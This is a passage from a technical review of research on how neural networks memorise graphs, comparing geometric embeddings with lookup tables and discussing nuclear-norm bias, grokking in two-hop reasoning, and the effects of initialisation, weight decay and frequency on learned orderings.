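The third and fourth rows follow the constructions of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, and both need more bits than a table. The last row is a more compact code, which needs as many bits as the table. It can't be much smaller, because the nodes have arbitrary labels. There are about 2 to the power of 110,000 ways to label this graph, so no method can represent each of them in fewer than about 110,000 bits.

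Ravfogel and colleagues reach a similar result for random facts. Their geometric construction needs about as many total parameters as a lookup table, but it puts them in the embeddings instead of the layers that do the computing.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also compare the total squared size of the parameters, which is what weight decay shrinks. A lookup table has one entry of size 1 for each link and direction, for a total of 20,000. In an arrangement, linked nodes need a dot product of at least 1, so their embeddings need a length of roughly 1 or more, and the total is at least 10,001. The arrangement could therefore be smaller by a factor of two at most. That advantage disappears if the model stores each link in one direction only, yet a small transformer trained in one direction still formed a geometry.

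A large-scale arrangement can have a much larger total than this minimum. If the ring of 15 is placed on a circle and neighbours must outscore nodes two steps away by 1, the squared radius must be about 4.1. The total is then 61 for the circle, compared with 30 for the table. On a ring of 100 nodes, the totals are about 17,000 and 200. The table totals leave out the embeddings, which would add 15 and 100 if each had length one. On a ring with many nodes, a node's neighbours lie in almost the same direction as the nodes two steps away, so the embeddings must be very long to separate them. Adding finer patterns reduces the total but makes the arrangement more local.

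Denser graphs can change the verdict. With b bits per coordinate, embeddings take up less space than the table once the number of links per node exceeds

m × b / log₂(number of nodes).

For 10,001 nodes with ten four-bit coordinates each, coordinates take less space than a lookup table only if the graph has more than about three links per node, and the path-star graph has one. If the 10,001 nodes instead formed a ring, with each linked to the nearest 500 on either side, the table would have to list five million links, which takes 70 million bits. Storing each node's position on the ring would take 14 bits per node, or about 140,000 bits in total. Extra links favour coordinates only if they follow such a pattern, because a dense random graph has no compact arrangement.

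Compactness could therefore help explain the geometry of word embeddings, since a table of all the co-occurrences would be much larger than the embeddings. It doesn't explain why a geometry also forms with a ring or a path-star graph.

### Filling in a table with missing entries

A stronger explanation comes from how networks split a large matrix into a product of smaller ones. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned where people live and what language some of them speak, then had to infer the language of the others.

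Suppose that Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and that training says Alice speaks French but does not mention Raul's language. A table of weights then has one missing entry:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

If training keeps the sum of the squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm) small, it sets the missing entry to 0. The nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of the separate patterns that make up the table. If the missing entry is 1, both rows are the same, so there is one pattern, with strength 2. If it is 0, there are two patterns, with strengths 1.62 and 0.62, for a total of 2.24. Keeping the nuclear norm small therefore sets the missing entry to 1, which fills in the missing fact.

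Huang and colleagues show that the network's parameterisation determines which of the two norms gradient descent favours. Their model is a transformer with a single attention layer, whose output and value matrices, O and V, affect the answer only through the product O Vᵀ. Training can adjust this product directly or adjust O and V separately. Both versions can represent the same answers, but training favours a small Frobenius norm in the first and a small nuclear norm in the second. The nuclear norm appears because it equals the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared entries of O and V, among all pairs with the same product.

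The test used 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and implications. Four people shared each pair, and the implication appeared in training for only one of them. The versions with separate matrices and with a combined matrix both fitted the training data, but only the one with separate matrices answered correctly for the other three people. In the theory, the correct answer's margin over the alternatives is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58, with separate matrices and 0 with the combined matrix.

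The same preference also leads models to make false associations. When five pretrained language models were fine-tuned on invented pairings, such as a sport with a type of music, they tended to extend those pairings to new people.

The dot product of two embeddings is also a factorisation, so a similar preference might explain geometric memory. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reply that Huang and colleagues' task leaves entries of a two-hop table missing, whereas edge memorisation specifies which pairs are linked and which aren't, so the one-hop table has no entries to fill in. They accept that filling in missing entries may help when training includes multi-hop questions.

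### Are the scores really fixed?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues concede that a preference for a small nuclear norm might still play a role in edge memorisation, perhaps because the logits are not fully determined. This weakens their reply considerably. Although no entry is missing, training doesn't fix the exact score in any entry. It specifies which answers are correct, so the score for A with C only has to be well below the score for A with B. Huang and colleagues' theorem likewise requires each correct answer to lead by at least 1 but leaves the actual scores open.

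A ring of six nodes is small enough to work out how the nuclear norm limits this freedom. In each row of the table, neighbours score at least 1 higher than nodes two or three steps away.

| Arrangement of scores | Itself | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table of links | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Smallest norm, if neighbours must also beat the node itself | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 6 |
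| Smallest norm, if self-matches don't count | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Circle alone, if self-matches don't count | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 6 |

The scores in the second row are the plain table's scores minus a constant, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the model's probabilities. So if a node's score with itself counts, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm makes the same predictions as a lookup table. If another part of the network suppresses self-matches, the best solution uses only three of the ring's six patterns: the two that form the circle, and a zigzag. A probe could read the nodes' positions on the circle from these embeddings, but the scores are still the same for nodes two steps apart and nodes three steps apart.

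The nuclear norm could therefore account for some of the geometry in the wider sense, where the embeddings contain more than the outputs show, but in this example it does not produce scores that fall steadily with distance. The example is limited because Huang and colleagues' result is for a product of two matrices. Longer products favour a few strong patterns even more, and a transformer has many layers with nonlinear steps between them.

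### What might still explain it

Other accounts of memorisation and geometry rely on pressures that the small-graph experiments exclude or leave unmeasured. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) attributes geometry to a task's symmetries, together with partial memorisation and low-dimensional embeddings. It proves that, for chains and rings, embeddings that respect the right symmetry recover the graph. But its tasks concern distances and comparisons, so the training data already include some information about the graph's large-scale structure. When 512-dimensional embeddings are trained only on the links of a 15-node ring, they have neither that information nor a tight limit on dimensions.

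*Implicit Bias and Invariance* (2025) is more relevant to the idea that a preference for small parameters steers the model away from a lookup table. It studies how Hopfield networks, an older design for associative memory, memorise whole graphs. Gradient descent favours the smallest weights that fit the examples, and this preference leads to guarantees that the network will generalise. A network can therefore benefit from small weights even when its task is to memorise, although storing many graphs is a different problem from storing the links of one.

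This preference may also be too weak for harder tasks. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that implicit regularisation was no longer enough for two-hop questions as the data became more complex. Weight decay or smaller initial weights restored much of the performance.

The starting weights can also determine whether memorising edges produces a geometry or a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained their linear network on the ring of 15 at a low learning rate without weight decay. When the random starting embeddings had a standard deviation of 0.02, a weak geometry formed. When it was 1, the embeddings stayed nearly perpendicular and the network ended with a lookup table. Both runs had the same design, data and number of steps. An explanation based only on properties of the final solution must therefore either show that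 the second run stopped too early or account for the starting weights.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that pressure on a subtler measure, such as flatness or the spectral norm, might steer training away from a lookup table. A solution is flat if small changes to its parameters hardly affect the training penalty. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch any vector. They also consider the opposite possibility, that the transformer's geometry is less orderly than the simple two-layer model's because there is no such pressure.

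The two runs on the ring would be good for comparing these measures, because one network holds a geometry and the other a lookup table. The comparison would have to control for the scale of the weights, since making one layer's weights larger and another's smaller can change how flat the solution appears without changing the outputs.

The comparison would be harder in a deep network, where the two kinds of storage are not cleanly separated. One partial solution is to use a task with no structure for a geometry to represent. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on random binary sequences. Attention passed on information about which sequence the model was processing, while the feed-forward layers stored memories specific to the dataset. Training the same transformer on unconnected pairs and then on a connected graph with the same number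 of links would show which changes in its layers come from the connections.

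## How long does the global structure take to form, and does it last?

On the small graphs, a lookup table formed in two training steps and a geometry in about a hundred. Part of this difference arose because the runs used different learning rates, which set how far each step moves the parameters. Noroozizadeh and colleagues got the two-step table at a rate of 0.1, which was too high for a geometry to form in the same network with trainable embeddings. At rates of 0.01 and 0.001, a geometry appeared after about 200 steps.

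If all these runs used plain gradient descent, multiplying the rate by the number of steps gives a fairer comparison. The table then took 0.2 units of training, while the geometry took 2 units at the rate of 0.01 and 0.2 units at the rate of 0.001. (With plain gradient descent, a rate ten times lower should need about ten times as many steps, so the figure of 200 is probably rough.)

The lookup table also takes longer to form in narrow networks. With 32 numbers per embedding instead of 512, it took about 500 steps on the small path-star graph and the grid. With 16 numbers, it took about 1,000 steps on the irregular graph. So a narrow network can take longer to build a lookup table than a wide one takes to form a geometry.

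On the large path-star graphs, accuracy on unseen paths began to rise after a couple of thousand of the 50,000 training epochs. For the graph with 50,001 nodes, each epoch covers 107,500 examples, made up of every link in both directions and every training path. That takes at least 105 steps at the largest batch size Noroozizadeh and colleagues tried, so the first gains came after roughly 200,000 steps or more.

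In Singh's ranking experiment, the transformer fits the neighbouring pairs almost at once. Its accuracy on distant pairs rises later, along with the share of the embeddings' variance explained by the first principal component. So for a while the model answers the trained pairs correctly even though its item embeddings do not yet lie along a line.

### Grokking

Singh compares this delay to grokking, in which a network succeeds on unseen cases only long after it has fitted its training data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Power and colleagues (2022) with first defining the effect. Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose graph memorisation as a minimal example of grokking. The parallel is loose, because edge memorisation holds out no links and so has no unseen cases on which accuracy could rise; the late change is in the embeddings.

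Two-hop questions measure the delay more clearly. A model might learn that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and then be asked when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the bridge entity, meaning the one that appears in both facts.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, along with many of the two-hop facts that follow from them. In one run, the training data included 7.2 two-hop facts for each random fact that could be used to build them. After about 14,000 steps, the model had fitted over 99% of its training data, but its accuracy on unseen two-hop facts had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many.

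The delay depended more on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts than on the amount of data. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen two-hop facts before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not change the delay, measured in epochs.

Wang and colleagues also examined the network during the delay and found that its middle layers contained the bridge entity throughout. The second hop, in which the upper layers use the bridge entity to retrieve the answer, was slow to form. Until it formed, the network probably retrieved memorised answers directly from the question.

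They argue that the change happens because combining facts requires less storage. With nine two-hop facts per single fact, a network that memorises everything has to store about 380,000 facts. A network that combines facts needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts, one in its lower layers and one in its upper layers. Training that favours small weights would then gradually favour the second solution. This explanation doesn't apply to memorising the links of a ring or a path-star graph, where a geometry saves little or no space.

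Noroozizadeh and colleagues interpret the memorising phase of these two-hop experiments as associative memory and the later phase as geometric memory. But Wang and colleagues found that the model does two lookups in a row, each from a separate store of facts. A model can therefore grok two-hop questions without placing linked entities close together.

Wang and colleagues included 5% of the facts in training only on their own, never as part of a two-hop fact. After two million steps, the model still showed no success on questions that joined two of these facts. The two separate stores also explain this failure, because training did not require the upper layers to store the isolated facts.

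### Which part of a two-hop answer comes late?

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested isolated facts in each hop separately. Their transformer first memorised its training data, then learned to answer unseen combinations of ordinary facts. Later, it could also answer questions with an isolated fact in the first hop, but it consistently failed when the isolated fact was in the second. This agrees with the result from Wang and colleagues, because they had used isolated facts for both hops.

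A model trained only on two-hop questions, without single facts, also learned to answer unseen two-hop questions, though considerably later. When Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second hop of every training question, the model could still use those facts in the first hop but not in the second hop.

The model could work out the first hop long before it could use the result. During the memorising phase, Ye and colleagues could already read the correct bridge entity from a middle layer in 92% of cases where it came from an ordinary fact. But at that stage "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" would have had quite different representations, although both refer to Michelle. As the model began to generalise, its representations of the same bridge entity became similar across questions. When Ye and colleagues then moved one of these representations into another question, the model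 often answered as if that question were about the new bridge entity. It had almost never done so during the memorising phase.

This clustering is a form of geometry that brings together different descriptions of one entity, which gives the second lookup a consistent input. A geometric memory in the sense of Noroozizadeh and colleagues would also bring together linked entities, as a map of a graph does.

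Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The training data required grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers required grew linearly. A curriculum reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

On the path-star graphs, by contrast, models could relate nodes up to eight links apart without a curriculum. A likely reason is that the correct first node is the root's neighbour that is closest to the leaf. Closeness is much less useful for finding the mother of someone's employer, because each hop follows a particular relation. One would expect exponential growth if the model has to learn a chain of lookups.

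He et al. asked whether grokking requires such long training. They used transformers that share parameters between layers, so that both hops can draw on the same stored facts, and tested them on questions with isolated facts. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to recover the right bridge entity consistently on the test questions, but its answers stabilised only after a million steps.

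He and colleagues then added training questions that used the isolated facts in both hops. The model now needed only about 300,000 steps, and it recovered the bridge entity in every test question that it answered correctly. They conclude that grokking extends a method the model already has to facts that the training data covered poorly. The extra questions made the test easier, though, because the model had practised using each of these facts in both hops.

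In another run, He and colleagues added questions that used the isolated facts only in the second hop. Accuracy again rose long after the model had fitted its training data, but the model did not reach its correct answers through the right bridge entity. A late rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has formed the expected structure. He and colleagues tested only transformers with shared parameters and caution that the results may not extend to standard ones.

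### Structure that forms without a delay

Some structure forms gradually from the start. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 while a transformer with about 300 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of text. They used a linear probe to read each number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The probe's accuracy rose smoothly.

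One possible reason is that ordinary text doesn't contain a small set of facts that the model can finish memorising before it learns anything more general. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on about 500,000 addition problems with numbers of up to three digits, for roughly 1,000 passes. With the AdamW optimiser, one run grokked and another never generalised, although only the random seed differed. So for small datasets, a single training curve may be weak evidence of how long the delay usually lasts, or whether it ends.

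Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found that models generalised first and memorised later, the reverse of grokking. They created an artificial language of 250 tokens in five categories, where a token from category M was always followed by one from N, and a token from P by one from Q. They then gave the models artificial tokens from points along the line in embedding space between the average M token and the average P token. Within 300 to 700 iterations, depending on the model, the models predicted N tokens for points near the M end and Q tokens for points near the P end. The predictions changed smoothly in between.

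The categories are easy to learn because each M token occurs in training with about 40 of the 50 N tokens. A model can learn what usually follows an M token long before it memorises the individual pairs. A ring or a path-star graph offers no such shortcut, because the model can't tell from the other links whether a particular link exists.

### Comparing the step counts

The table collects the measured times. A dash means that there is no separate figure.

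| Task | Model | Training data fitted | Structure formed or unseen cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links of small graphs | Wide linear network, frozen embeddings | 2 steps | No geometry possible |
| Links of small graphs | Wide linear network, trainable embeddings | – | About 100 to 200 steps |
| Path-finding on large path-star graphs | 12-layer transformer | – | First gains after about 2,000 epochs |
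| Ranking 10, 15 or 20 items | One-layer transformer | Almost at once | Later, within 50,000 steps |
| Two-hop questions | 8-layer transformer | 14,000 steps | About 700,000 steps |
| Two-hop questions with isolated facts | Transformer with shared parameters | 100,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| The same, with extra training questions | Transformer with shared parameters | – | 300,000 steps |
| Token categories | Transformers with 2 or 4 layers | – | 300 to 700 iterations |

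Step counts are not directly comparable across the experiments. Singh's chain of 15 items has 28 training pairs and a batch size of 64, so in 50,000 steps the model trains on each pair about 114,000 times. In the same number of steps, the eight-layer transformer trains on each of its examples about 80 times. The experiments also use different learning rates and different criteria for success.

The ratio between the two times within each run is safer to compare. It is about 50 for the eight-layer transformer and 10 for the one with shared parameters, although the shared-parameter model had the harder test.

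### Why longer chains take longer

For a ranking task, the length of the chain should itself affect training time. The following calculation uses an idealised model without weight decay. Each item has one score, all scores start at zero, and the loss is a squared penalty on any difference between neighbouring scores that isn't 1.

The table shows the start of training for seven items, A to G, if each step moves an item's score by a quarter of the net push on it. As in the chain A–E, the pushes on the interior items cancel at first, so only the scores of the two end items change. The scores of E, F and G are the negatives of those of C, B and A.

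| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| End of training | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The order spreads inwards from the ends, one item per step. The remaining error is a mixture of patterns, the same eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian that describe the chain as a map, and each fades at its own rate. For N items, the slowest rate is

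2 − 2cos(π/N),

which is the eigenvalue of the Fiedler vector. The next table gives this rate for several lengths, and the time until the gap in the middle of the chain reaches half its final size. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Items | Slowest rate | Time until the middle gap is half formed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.382 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.198 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 9.5 |
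| 15 | 0.044 | 21 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 38 |

Lengthening the chain from 7 items to 20 cuts the slowest rate to an eighth. For long chains, doubling the length makes training take about four times as long. These figures assume that training adds up the penalties for all the pairs. If it averages them instead, as is common, each pair counts for less in a longer chain, and the slowest rate is about 25 times lower with 20 items than with 7.

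The calculation doesn't explain why Singh's model fits neighbouring pairs before it can rank distant ones. If each item has a single score, the model ranks the distant pairs correctly as soon as it ranks all the neighbouring pairs correctly. A delay is possible only if the network can also fit the neighbouring pairs in another way, such as with a table of stored pairs that competes with the scores.

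If the network has such a table, and its entries are learned as fast as the scores, the table fits the middle links before the order has spread in from the ends. Once those links are right, no error remains to push the scores further apart. At the end of training, the scores supply only 0.077 of the required difference of 1 in the middle of a seven-item chain, and 0.00013 in a chain of 20. The scores are still in the right order, but a little noise would hide that order.

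The order in this network never gets stronger later in training, so competition with a table explains the delay but not the eventual success. Weight decay wouldn't help, because training from zero already ends at the smallest weights that fit the data. Grokking on a chain would need something this model leaves out, perhaps embeddings that keep changing after the network has fitted the pairs.

### Decay after the peak

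In Singh's runs, the order did not last. Accuracy on distant pairs and the share of variance on the first component both fell after their peak, while the weight decay setting stayed the same. Under his theory, weight decay favours a straight line, so longer training should have made the line cleaner. Singh acknowledges that the theory describes only the best solution, not the course of training.

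The items must have moved off the line or out of order along it during the decline, because uniform shrinking of the embeddings would leave both the order and the share of variance unchanged. Further memorisation of individual pairs or a period of unstable training could have caused this. Restarting from the peak with a lower learning rate would help to tell these two causes apart, since it should reduce instability.

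The experiment with token categories gives more direct evidence that memorisation can gradually remove a structure. Over 500,000 iterations, the smooth change between categories faded in a model with 32-dimensional embeddings. In a model with 128-dimensional embeddings, it had weakened by iteration 76,000 and later disappeared. Even an artificial token at the centre of category M no longer led this larger model to predict N tokens. The structure in the smallest model stayed intact, but that run lasted only 5,000 iterations.

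Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott argue that as a model memorises individual sequences, training changes its behaviour only around the real tokens, and the space between them loses its meaning. The largest model still gave the right category a high probability after real tokens, though lower than before. The disappearance of the global structure may therefore partly reflect how the model treats artificial tokens, which never appear in training.

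Their second experiment avoids this problem by using only real tokens. They trained three models for a million iterations on strings from another artificial language and compared the probabilities of the training strings with those of held-out grammatical strings. At first, both rose together. In the smallest model, both stayed close to what knowledge of the grammar alone would justify. In the two larger models, the training strings later became more probable than that and the held-out strings less probable.

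A change in the training data can also make accuracy collapse, as it did in the path-star models that first memorised the links and were then trained only on path-finding. Noroozizadeh and colleagues got more stable results by mixing the two kinds of examples throughout training.

In the simple model with only embeddings, the risk of collapse towards the constant pattern depends on the graph. At the start of training, the strongest pattern, which is nearly constant, has a growth rate of zero for a ring, where every item has two links. For the chain A–E, the rate is about 0.06 because the end items have only one link. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest stopping training early to avoid this collapse.

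Only a few runs, all with small models, show decay while the training data stay the same. These are Singh's runs on chains of three lengths and the runs with the larger models in the two artificial-language experiments. He et al., by contrast, report that their model's answers became stable after a million steps.

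## Which training conditions favour it?

On the ring of 15, the size of the random starting embeddings determined whether the model learned a geometry or a lookup table. Other choices also matter, including the direction of the links in the training data, the learning rate, and how often each ranking appears. Most comparisons come from small networks, and some change two conditions at once.

### Links in both directions

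A model that has learned to name B when given A often can't name A when given B. This failure, known as the reversal curse, is expected of a lookup table. If the embeddings are perpendicular and have length one, the matrix that stores the link from A to B gives B a score of 1 after A, but gives A a score of 0 after B. A model that stores links only as dot products between embeddings can't have the reversal curse, because the dot product is the same in both directions.

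Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on their large path-star graphs using links that lead away from the root, links that lead towards it, or both. They always added path-finding examples. The models then had to write out whole paths for unseen leaves, either from root to leaf or from leaf to root.

| Links in training | Path from root to leaf | Path from leaf to root |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the root only | Poor | Poor |
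| Towards the root only | Fails | Succeeds, mainly on smaller graphs |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds, and usually faster |

The usual task, from root to leaf, required training on links in both directions. But the failures with only one direction don't show that the nodes of a path had failed to cluster. For example, c3 could be the unseen leaf in the small path-star graph. If all links lead away from the root, c3 occurs in training only as the answer after c2, so the model first receives it as an input in the test. If all links lead towards the root, the model never practises going from c1 to c2 or from c2 to c3, so it would get the path wrong even if it chose c1 correctly.

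Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether the missing links damage the geometry or the model's ability to retrieve what it has stored. For a model trained only on links towards the root, scoring just the first node would help distinguish these possibilities.

The small transformer did form a geometry from links in one direction, but that doesn't contradict these results, because the test examined only its embeddings and didn't require it to produce paths.

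### Links from a node to itself

On the ring of 15, the geometry formed with or without self-links, but self-links removed most of the zigzags. Without self-links, the two patterns in the matrix of links that form the circle are slightly weaker than the strongest zigzags. Adding self-links makes these two patterns about three times as strong as the strongest zigzags.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains why identity statements, training examples that map an item to itself, improved two-hop reasoning in other work. But a two-hop model also has to produce the bridge entity, such as Michelle, in a form that its second lookup can use as an input. Training the model to map "Michelle" to "Michelle" could instead help by bringing the output and input forms together, without changing how the model arranges different people. One could compare these explanations by checking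 whether identity statements reduce zigzags in a two-hop model's embeddings.

### Single links or whole paths

One negative result suggests that training on whole paths may help less than training on single links. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, *ALPINE* (2024), by Siwei Wang, Yifei Shen and colleagues, found that models trained on paths through graphs of fewer than 500 nodes could infer only paths and parts of paths they had already seen. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect the models failed because they trained only on paths and never memorised the links separately.

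This is plausible because a path shows each link together with a particular goal and particular earlier nodes. The model can learn what comes next there without learning the link in general. In a single-link example, the model has to predict the neighbours from one node alone.

However, the conjecture rests on comparing studies that differ in several ways. Khona and colleagues also trained on paths, but of varying lengths, and their models found routes between unseen pairs. A set of paths may also show many links in only one direction, and the large path-star models failed when this was the case, even though they had trained on single links. A direct test would be to train one model on a fixed set of paths, then add the single links, then the reversed links.

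### Starting values, learning rate and regularisation

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a linear network on the ring of 15 for 10,000 steps under several settings, with 512 numbers per embedding. The table also gives two results of the edited-layer test, in which a positive lead of neighbours over unlinked nodes confirms that the embeddings hold the graph.

| Standard deviation of starting embeddings | Learning rate | Weight decay | Dropout | Result |
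|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | None | Geometry, with a lead of 7.87 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | None | Lookup table, with a lead of −0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | None | More geometric |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10 | None | More geometric, with zigzags |
| 1 | 0.001 | None | 0.4 | More geometric, with zigzags |

The results make sense if they depend on how far training can move the embeddings relative to their starting size. Noroozizadeh and colleagues list AdamW as their optimiser, which rescales the gradient so that each step changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate. If these runs used it with a constant rate of 0.0001, an embedding's numbers could move by about 1 over 10,000 steps. That is 50 times a starting standard deviation of 0.02, but only about equal to a starting standard deviation of 1. At a rate of 0.1, they could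 move by up to 1,000.

Large starting embeddings also make it easier for the network to build a lookup table. Each score multiplies the middle layer by two embeddings, so when the embeddings are long, a tiny change to the middle layer changes the scores greatly. The network can then fit the links before the embeddings have moved far from their random starting positions.

This resembles the difference between the rich regime and lazy learning, where training hardly changes a network's representations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that the parallel is disputed, because building a lookup table also requires changing the weights substantially.

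A higher learning rate does not always help, though, because 0.1 was too high when the starting embeddings were small.

The weight decay of 10 in the table is also extreme. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001, it shrinks every parameter by 0.1% per step, so less than 0.01% of the random starting embeddings would remain after 10,000 steps. With the weight decay of 0.01 that Noroozizadeh and colleagues used for their large graphs, 99% would remain at the same learning rate. The run shows that erasing the random start can lead to a geometry, but it is weak evidence about the effect of weight decay at ordinary strengths. The effect of dropout is even less certain, because the dropout run also used a learning rate ten times higher than that of the run that produced a lookup table.

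### Weight tying and pause tokens

Small transformers can form a geometry without weight tying. The large path-star transformers all tied their embeddings, so it is unknown how much tying matters at that scale. Tying might help because every example with a node as its answer also trains that node's input embedding.

Pause tokens, the filler tokens in the path-finding prompts, speed up learning. Noroozizadeh and colleagues placed them after the leaf and did not train the model to predict anything at their positions. On every graph they tried, adding a few pause tokens raised accuracy for a given amount of training, and adding more sped up learning further. They used as many pause tokens as the path had nodes, which was 5, 6 or 10.

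The model does not write intermediate nodes at the pause tokens. Pause tokens also don't add layers, so they don't allow a longer chain of successive lookups. Since the single-link examples contain no pause tokens, the tokens most likely help the model use the stored graph. Nobody seems to have checked whether the embeddings also differ with pause tokens.

### Does a ranking need weight decay?

Singh reports that his ranking transformers never organise when trained without weight decay, and takes this as support for his minimum-norm argument. Noroozizadeh and colleagues find a geometry on the ring without weight decay or dropout. Russin and colleagues use a ranking task like Singh's, but without weight decay.

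| | Ranking from scratch | Naming neighbours on a ring | Ranking after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer | Linear network with one middle layer | Four-layer transformer |
| Numbers per embedding | 32 or 64 | 512 | 256 |
| Answer | One of two relation tokens | Another node | Higher or lower |
| Outcome without weight decay | Reported never to organise | Geometry | Accuracy rises with distance |

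Width alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because all three networks have more embedding dimensions than items to arrange. The tasks differ more. On the ring, the answer is another node, so with tied embeddings, training compares the nodes' embeddings with one another. In Singh's task, the answer is a relation token, so training affects an item's embedding only through the item's use as an input.

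Even so, ranking in general doesn't require weight decay. Most of Kay and colleagues' recurrent networks ranked every untrained pair correctly without any penalty on weights or activity, as long as training could adjust all their weights. Cheng and Lippl's theory doesn't need weight decay either.

Russin and colleagues' networks are a less direct counterexample. They learned a new order from questions about neighbouring items only, and their accuracy then rose with the distance between items. But their pretraining had included ranking problems at all distances, with the facts in the prompt, and a tenth of the later training examples were also problems of this kind. The networks could already compare items and only had to learn the order of seven particular ones.

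Part of the conflict may come from what "organise" means. Singh makes the claim in one sentence, without figures, and elsewhere measures organisation by the share of the embeddings' variance on the first principal component. In his proof, weight decay removes the parts of an embedding that don't affect the score. Without weight decay, those parts could keep their random starting values, and a network could rank every pair correctly even though its embeddings don't lie near a line.

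Suppose each of 15 items is represented by 32 numbers. One number holds the item's score, with a gap of 0.5 between neighbours, and the other 31 keep their random starting values. The order accounts for only about 14% of the variance if those random values have a standard deviation of 1, but more than 99% if their standard deviation is 0.02. The ranking is perfect in both cases, but the first principal component would show it clearly only in the second.

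One could try to resolve the conflict by training Singh's transformer on the chain of 15 with several strengths of weight decay, including zero, and with starting standard deviations of both 0.02 and 1. One would run each setting with several random seeds and measure both accuracy on distant pairs and the share of variance. If the small starting values produce a line without weight decay, the conflict comes mostly from initialisation. If accuracy is high but no line appears, it comes from the measurement. If accuracy on distant pairs stays low without weight decay whatever the starting values, Singh's claim holds for his transformer. Training the same transformer to name neighbours on a ring would show whether the task explains the difference.

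### Frequent and conflicting orderings

Researchers have usually trained a network on one chain or graph. Russin and colleagues instead trained transformers on 100 orderings of the same items, with a cue token to indicate which ordering applied. Every training prompt also listed the relevant neighbouring pairs. A network could therefore either store an ordering in its parameters or work out the answer from the prompt.

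The frequencies of the orderings followed a Zipf distribution, in which the m-th most common ordering appears in proportion to m^(−α), so a higher α makes the distribution more uneven. Russin and colleagues tried 14 values of α from 0 to 10 and trained ten networks with each. As α rose, accuracy increased on stored orderings but fell on new orderings given in the prompt. The networks did well on both when α was between 2 and 4.

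They explain this pattern by arguing that learning an ordering takes a lot of work but leaves little to do for each later question about it. In their illustration, learning an ordering takes as much work as 160 steps of inference. If a question takes an average of 3.5 steps to work out and one step to answer from memory, the steps saved equal the work of learning after 64 questions.

However, the networks were not penalised for using more steps, so this doesn't explain how gradient descent produces the result. A simpler explanation is that a higher exponent gives the network less practice at using the prompt. At an exponent of 10, only about 6,400 of the 6.4 million training sequences used anything other than the most common ordering, so the network rarely needed the prompt. At an exponent of 4, nearly 500,000 sequences used a less common ordering.

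Part of the improvement on stored orderings also comes from the test, which drew orderings with the same frequencies as training. The last column below gives the accuracy of a network that stores only the most common ordering and guesses on the others.

| Exponent | Share of the most common ordering | Accuracy from storing only that ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 51% |
| 1 | 19% | 60% |
| 2 | 61% | 81% |
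| 3 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 92% | 96% |

High accuracy at exponents of 2 to 4 therefore doesn't show that a network stored many orderings. Testing every ordering equally often would show whether it had. The experiment also provides little evidence about building an order from local links, because its training questions covered distances from one to six.

A second experiment does restrict the new training questions to neighbours. Russin and colleagues trained each of ten pretrained networks for another 1,600 steps on between one and ten orderings. In one version, the orderings conflicted because they ranked the same seven items differently under different cues. In the other, each ordering had its own seven items. Accuracy on the first ordering fell as the number of orderings grew, and more steeply when the orderings conflicted.

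In both versions, adding orderings leaves less practice for each one, so the extra harm from reusing items must have another cause. When the orderings use separate items, their scores don't conflict. A to G and H to N can both have scores from 3 down to −3, because no question compares the two groups. But if one cue means A > B > C and another means C > B > A, a single score per item can't satisfy both, and equal training on the two pulls the scores towards a tie. The network needs a different score for each item under each cue and a way to select the right one. The version with separate items used only one cue, so some of the difference may come from having to learn to use the cues.

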